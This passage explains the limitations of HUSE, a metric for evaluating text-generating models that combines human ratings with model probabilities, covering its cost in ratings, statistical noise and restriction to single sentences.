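If the ratings poorly predict how often people write a sentence, HUSE will be too high, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is good. HUSE also requires the model's probabilities, so it can't be used on GANs or any language model whose developer doesn't disclose them.

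The method also needs many ratings. Hashimoto and colleagues used 100 human and 100 generated sentences for each test, which required 4,000 ratings. With so few sentences, each HUSE score has a standard error of roughly 0.05 or 0.06. The drop from 0.53 to 0.26 is much larger than that, but the drop from 0.56 to 0.49 on chat replies could be due to chance. All their tests used single sentences, and people would find it much harder to rate how typical a whole essay is.
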